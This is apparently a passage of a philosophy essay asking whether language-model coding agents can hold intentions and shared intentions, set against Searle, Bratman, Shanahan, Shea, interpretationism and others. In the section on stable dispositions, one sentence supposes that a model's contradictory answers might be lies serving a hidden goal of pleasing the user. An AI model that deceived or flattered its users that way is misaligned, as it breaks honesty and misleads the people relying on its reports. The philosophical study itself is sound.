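In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) give a version of the functional view. They list seven capacities: representing the world, having goals, working out how well each option serves them, choosing, planning, learning from surprises, and doing all this without outside control. Together, these let a system keep pursuing a goal as circumstances change. Chai and Railton therefore treat agency as a "functional kind", which comes in degrees and can exist in any material. On their view, a sponge larva and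 a robotic vacuum cleaner both have a little agency. But someone could accept that a system is organised like an agent and still doubt that it intends anything.

### Searle's room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) discusses a program that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although this isn't stated in the story. Searle then imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English for matching some symbols with others by their shapes. He gets so good at this that people outside can't tell his answers from a native speaker's. He does everything the program does, but he understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for a mental state that is about something, such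 as an intention.

Suppose the man in the room does the coding agent's job. On Monday the rules tell him to write some characters on a slip and file it. On Tuesday they tell him to fetch the slip and pass other characters out of the room, which causes a server to start copying customer records. He doesn't intend to copy anything, because he doesn't know there is a database.

The usual reply is that the man is only one component, and that the intention belongs to the whole system of man, rules and slips. A defender of language agents needs this reply, because the agents' plans are often stored in a file outside the model. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the slips and work outdoors, so that the whole system would be inside him, and he would still understand nothing.

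This answer assumes that any understanding inside the man would have to be his. Someone who had memorised the agent's entire program might have plans running in him that he could neither recognise nor report. That sounds bizarre, but so is memorising billions of numbers. Searle objects that this reasoning would attribute understanding to far too many things, since we can also describe the stomach as processing information. The functionalist can fairly reply that the full architecture requires much more than an input, an output and a program in between. It must keep a plan from one day to the next, search for ways to carry it out and reject proposals that conflict with it, and a stomach does none of these things.

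Explaining what makes the slip about a database is harder. A functionalist will point out that the slip leads to real records being copied, and that the man's rules make him write a new slip if the copy fails. Searle would reply that such connections only bring more symbols into the room. He thinks a machine could have intentions if its causal powers equalled the brain's, but he doesn't identify which powers matter. On his view, the improved coding agent's program gives it no intentions, however well organised the program is.

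### A we-intention in a vat

Searle would object to the five building blocks even if they were in a human brain. His example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, is a graduating class of business students who have learnt from Adam Smith that selfishness benefits everyone. Each intends to help humanity by pursuing his own interests, and expects the others to do the same, but they are hardly acting together. Searle concludes that cooperation has to be part of the attitude itself. We can't add it to the content of each student's intention, by saying that he intends to do his part in a *joint* action, because that would assume what we are trying to explain.

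The example is an effective objection to the theory it was aimed at, on which each person intends to do their part and has suitable beliefs about the others. It is a weak objection to Bratman's theory, which requires the graduates to intend that they help humanity by way of one another's intentions and that their plans mesh. They intend neither, and two of them may be planning to bankrupt each other.

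Searle thinks we-intentions depend on the Background, which includes a basic sense of other people as candidates for joint action. A partner model would not supply this sense, because it is a representation and the Background is not representational.

All the same, in a passage that the philosopher Ingvar Johansson quotes, Searle writes that collective intentionality "exists entirely in the heads of individual agents." Suppose someone pushes a stalled car, thinking he is helping a man beside him. The man may only be stretching his calves, or may not be there at all. On Searle's view, the helper still has the intention he would express as "we are pushing the car". A brain in a vat could have it too, if someone fed it the experience of having a partner.

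On Searle's account, whether the coding agent has a we-intention depends on the agent alone, so a tester could check for one using scripted messages in place of the programmer. Sharing an intention also depends on the programmer. According to the encyclopedia, Searle doesn't explain how the partners' intentions would have to be related, so even two systems with we-intentions might fail to share one.

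Many philosophers would reject the vat example because they think what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. A brain that had always been in a vat might have no thoughts about cars, because it had never had any contact with one. Searle can instead use the weaker case of a man who has often had real partners but is mistaken about having one today. That case is enough to justify a scripted test of a coding agent that has worked with people before.

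### Intention and consciousness

According to Kaufmann's *Self-in-a-Vat*, Searle holds that agency logically requires a conscious self that can initiate and carry out actions. This idea has some appeal because people act for reasons, and it is natural to think that reasons have to matter to a subject. If so, an unconscious coding agent would have no intentions, and giving it a better filter or longer-lasting plans would not change that.

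The functionalist can reply that an intention can guide what someone does while she isn't conscious of it. A programmer who intends to export the customer list at noon may spend the morning thinking about something else, yet her intention still keeps her from accepting an invitation to lunch. A defender of the consciousness condition will reply that the intention counts as hers because she *could* bring it to mind. If this means that she could report it, check it against her other plans and change it, an improved coding agent can do those things too. If it means that there would be something it was like for her to have the plan, the defender still needs to explain why this matters to intending, since the feeling plays no role in Bratman's account.

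In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) say that a system could have a limited form of agency without being conscious. They report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. By contrast, in a survey they cite, 67 per cent of American adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. Some researchers think that consciousness depends on fine-grained properties of living, metabolising bodies. Others think that it could exist in a computer, but that language models lack features such as feedback loops or a "global workspace" that brings together information from the system's separate parts.

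Anyone who thinks intentions require consciousness will therefore also want to know whether the improved agent is conscious, which the five building blocks don't cover. Researchers in the second group might become more confident if engineers added the missing loops, but no redesign of the software would make a difference to those in the first.

### Whether a language model can mean anything by "Friday"

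In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue more narrowly that words have meanings only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models lack these intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of a woman called Sita, who says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Suppose she thinks it is an animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would say that she has said something false, even though her listeners naturally take her to mean the cricket bat. So her intention helps to determine what she said. They extend the point to all words, since any string of letters could have had another meaning under different conventions.

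They don't require the intention to be explicit. Sita implicitly intends to say that an animal is stuck if her thought about the animal explains her words. This is close to a functional condition, but they give several arguments that language models don't meet it.

Before a model processes a text, software cuts it into short pieces and gives each a number. "Bat" gets the same initial number whether it means the animal or the cricket bat, so that number can't distinguish the two. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that each layer of the network then updates the word's representation using the surrounding text, so a model can represent the two meanings differently by the time it writes.

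Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that a model can at most intend to predict the next piece of text, because that is what developers train it to do. Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the "redescription fallacy", which means confusing what training rewarded with everything the trained system does. The inference also leaves out later stages of training, which reward other things, such as being helpful.

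**Randomness.** Sita might choose among several wordings, but they all express the same belief. Random sampling can lead a model to contradict itself when asked the same question again, which suggests that no settled belief explains any of its answers. This is their best argument, though it applies mostly to models without a stored plan. An agent with a stored plan may word its report in ten different ways and still copy the records on Tuesday every time.

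If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the line "copy the customer records on Tuesday night" in the agent's file means nothing until somebody reads it. The agent's "agreed" also wouldn't express the readiness to commit itself that Gilbert's theory requires. Some philosophers reply that models borrow the meanings of their words from the people who wrote the training text. Similarly, a student can refer to Peano even if she knows of him only from a website that wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer, following Saul Kripke, that a borrower has to intend to use the name as others do, which is why someone who calls his pet aardvark "Napoleon" isn't referring to the emperor.

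The improved agent seems to meet their definition of an implicit intention if its representation of the programmer's need for a fallback really explains why it writes "Friday". But they object that no language model could supply that representation. They are therefore rejecting the language model as a component, not the claim that the whole architecture would be sufficient.

### Representations and stable dispositions

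Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence for such representations is quite strong. They argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have placed on representing the world, such as carrying information about it and affecting what the system does.

One of their main examples is a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. A separate program could tell from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. The training games covered only three of the four possible opening moves, but the model played just as well after the fourth. Millière and Buckner also describe an experiment in which researchers altered the internal activity to "flip" a square, and the model's next move fitted the altered board. They add that later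 work found many partly conflicting local rules in the model, rather than one consistent method of tracking the game.

Goldstein and Levinstein are much less confident that language models have stable dispositions to act. To intend something, a system has to be disposed to pursue it in a range of circumstances, and a model may behave very differently if someone rewords its prompt slightly. They think this may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Coding agents that write a plan and follow it over many steps are striking evidence that models can have stable dispositions. But users set these agents' goals, each session may start without any memory of the last, and training may have given them only shallow habits that depend on the wording of the prompt. A plan file makes up for the missing memory. The shallow habits are a bigger problem, because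 a plan file doesn't make an agent more stable if the agent reads it differently each time.

They suggest two replies to the charge of instability. Perhaps each session creates a separate agent, so the one playing chess today has no interest in the poem a user requested yesterday. Or perhaps there is one stable goal underneath, such as pleasing the user, and the contradictory answers are lies.

Either reply would preserve the claim that the model has intentions, but would create a problem for the programmer. If every session is a new agent, the one that agreed to the plan on Monday no longer exists on Tuesday, and the plan file is a note to its successor. If the agent mainly wants to please her, it may give up the move as soon as she sounds annoyed. The second problem is less serious, since plenty of people have painted a house to please someone and still shared the intention to paint it.

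The full architecture would remove most of Goldstein and Levinstein's doubts, because it includes the stability they find missing. But to show that the plan was stable, the engineers would have to reword the prompt many times and find that the plan stayed the same, not just point to the file.

### When a model plays a part

Murray Shanahan, whom Goldstein and Levinstein cite on instability, has also suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. In a game of twenty questions, a bare model may say that it has thought of an animal without having settled on one. If the user asks it to regenerate its final answer, it may name a different animal that fits all its earlier replies. Only the character it is playing has chosen an animal. The coding agent's intention to protect the programmer's fallback might likewise belong only to a careful engineer the model is playing, just as the intention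 to avenge Hamlet's father belongs to Hamlet and not to the actor, who intends to give a good performance.

The comparison with theatre fails in an important respect, because the careful engineer really copies the records, whereas an actor playing Hamlet only pretends to stab Polonius. If a trained doctor plays a surgeon and, still in the role, really removes somebody's appendix, he intends to remove it. A sceptic can reply that the doctor has intentions of his own apart from the role, whereas the model may have none. But the functionalist doesn't need to find intentions in the model itself. If the model, the runtime and the plan file together keep the plan in place, the intention belongs to that whole system, and "the careful engineer" describes how the system is currently organised. Writing the animal's name in a hidden file before the first question would have had a similar effect in the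 guessing game.

It then matters how easily the character can be displaced. A tester could leave the plan file alone and change the agent's instructions so that it speaks as a cheerful intern. The plan belongs to the system if the agent still keeps the old server running until Friday. If it switches the server off on Wednesday, the plan belonged only to the earlier role, and the programmer has lost her partner without noticing. An agent with the full architecture should pass this test, since its plans are supposed to persist. Someone who thinks that all role-play is pretence will still deny that the system intends anything, but will have to explain how it moved a real database by following a pretended plan.

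### Whose unity of purpose?

In *Representation and Agency*, Shea argues that an agent must avoid constantly undermining itself, as well as have goals and work out how to reach them. For example, someone at a buffet may want both to eat and to keep his friends' good opinion. If he weighs these differently from one moment to the next, he may end up with neither, even if he chooses each step cleverly. Shea thinks this risk grows as a system's ways of choosing and controlling its behaviour become more complex, so complex agents need better mechanisms for keeping their goals coherent. He treats coherence as a matter of degree and notes that people are often quite incoherent. In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2025), he says that accounts of agency based on internal representations usually omit the requirement for coherence or fail to highlight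 it.

The improved coding agent does fairly well by this standard because its filter rejects plans that can't all succeed together. But it would also need to weigh cost against safety in much the same way on Wednesday as on Monday.

Teams are harder, because it isn't obvious whose purposes have to be unified. The thousand agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem were separate agents in one sense, but they worked under one lead towards one result. Building a team from copies of one model doesn't ordinarily unify it, because identical networks give the copies the same tendencies but not the same purposes. In Yao and colleagues' resource game, for example, two copies of one model with different projects sometimes overdrew the pool.

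The team is a better candidate. Chai and Railton allow that an organised group of agents can itself be capable of agency. In the Fermat team, the lead, the shared database and the grader kept the work consistent. But if the team is so unified that the thousand helpers are merely parts of one agent, that agent has nobody to share an intention with, just as someone's left and right hands don't share an intention to tie a shoelace.

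So each participant needs some unity of its own and enough independence to disagree. A helper that only carries out what the lead assigns is hard to distinguish from a part of a larger agent. A helper is a plausible partner if it keeps its own plan, notices when that plan clashes with a neighbour's and works out a compromise, even if both run on the same network. On this reading of Shea's requirement, two copies with the full architecture could share an intention, but we would have to find out how many agents there were before asking what they shared.

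### Looking inside and watching from outside

Goldstein and Levinstein are optimistic about finding this out by looking inside a model, since researchers have complete access to its internal activity, which they don't have with a brain. Friedman and Duede think this access is much less useful than it seems unless researchers also watch the model in many different situations.

One argument concerns the difference between believing a claim and accepting it. Someone who accepts a claim relies on it for the purpose at hand, but may not believe it. The coding agent might plan as if Monday's backup were sound without having a view on whether it is. A classifier that detected "the backup is sound" in the model's activity couldn't show whether the agent believed the claim or only accepted it. A tester could raise the stakes, for example by asking the agent to delete the original records, and see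 whether it first checks the backup.

Friedman and Duede use a similar argument against Williams, who thought that the "rabbit" feature showed little commitment because "habit" was active at the same time. They point out that human planners often have a Plan B, and choose a way of carrying out Plan A that leaves it available. The programmer is doing this with her old server, and nobody would say she isn't committed to the move. "Habit" might be a fallback too. We can't tell just from both features being active, but we could learn something by blocking "rabbit" halfway through the line.

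Friedman and Duede recommend varying a model's training, standing instructions, prompts and tools, and how much of the conversation it can still draw on. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, in which studying an ostrich feather alone would never reveal that flight exists.

Behavioural evidence also has limits. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in a huge store of possible exchanges. It would behave like a thinker without having anything most of us would call a plan. Millière and Buckner explain that language models are not literally like this, because they produce text that wasn't in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. Still, Block's example suggests that no amount of conversation can replace examining a system's internal workings. Friedman and Duede want to keep internal methods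 and use behaviour to guide them.

Friedman and Duede would not give a verdict based only on a diagram of the full architecture; they would ask to see the system at work. Similarly, nobody should credit STEAM's pilots with joint intentions because of a label in the code. Friedman and Duede also think people can answer many practical questions, including when to trust a model, without deciding whether it has mental states.

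### The best explanation of what a system does

According to interpretationism, which Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson made prominent, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if they figure in the best explanation of its behaviour. Nothing more is required, and on this view the system's internal organisation matters only because it affects how the system would behave.

Millière and Buckner describe two recent arguments of this kind. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever start from the fact that people say, and mean literally, that ChatGPT answered their question. They argue that only something with beliefs and intentions can answer a question, so anyone who accepts the description should accept that ChatGPT has them. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald start from a model's ability to coin new names. A model can make a picture out of typed characters and name one part of it. Nobody has used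 the name that way before, so its meaning can't come from the training text. They propose that if the best explanation of this is that the model intends to refer to that part, then it does.

Cappelen and Dever's argument relies heavily on how people talk. Searle observed in 1980 that we also say an automatic door "knows" when to open, and he thought this was because our tools extend our own purposes. An interpretationist can reply that we don't need to talk about doors this way, since a door's photoelectric cell explains everything it does. But nobody could predict what a coding agent will do over a week from the billions of numbers in its network. Block's machine is a harder problem for interpretationists, because it would behave just as a thinker does. They have to say that it has intentions, or add a condition about what is going on inside it.

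This makes interpretationism the position that attributes intentions most readily. It attributes them to the improved coding agent, and would do the same for a system with none of the same parts if it behaved in the same way. Attributing a *shared* intention requires more, because it has to explain the two partners' behaviour better than two separate explanations would. Suppose the agent reads the programmer's notes, postpones switching off the server and tells her what the extra days will cost. She decides that she can manage until Thursday, and the agent moves the date again. If we explained each partner's behaviour separately, it would look like luck that their plans keep coming back into line. But if the agent's prompt turned out to contain a rule never to switch off a server that a user still needs, that rule would explain the delay as well as a shared intention would.
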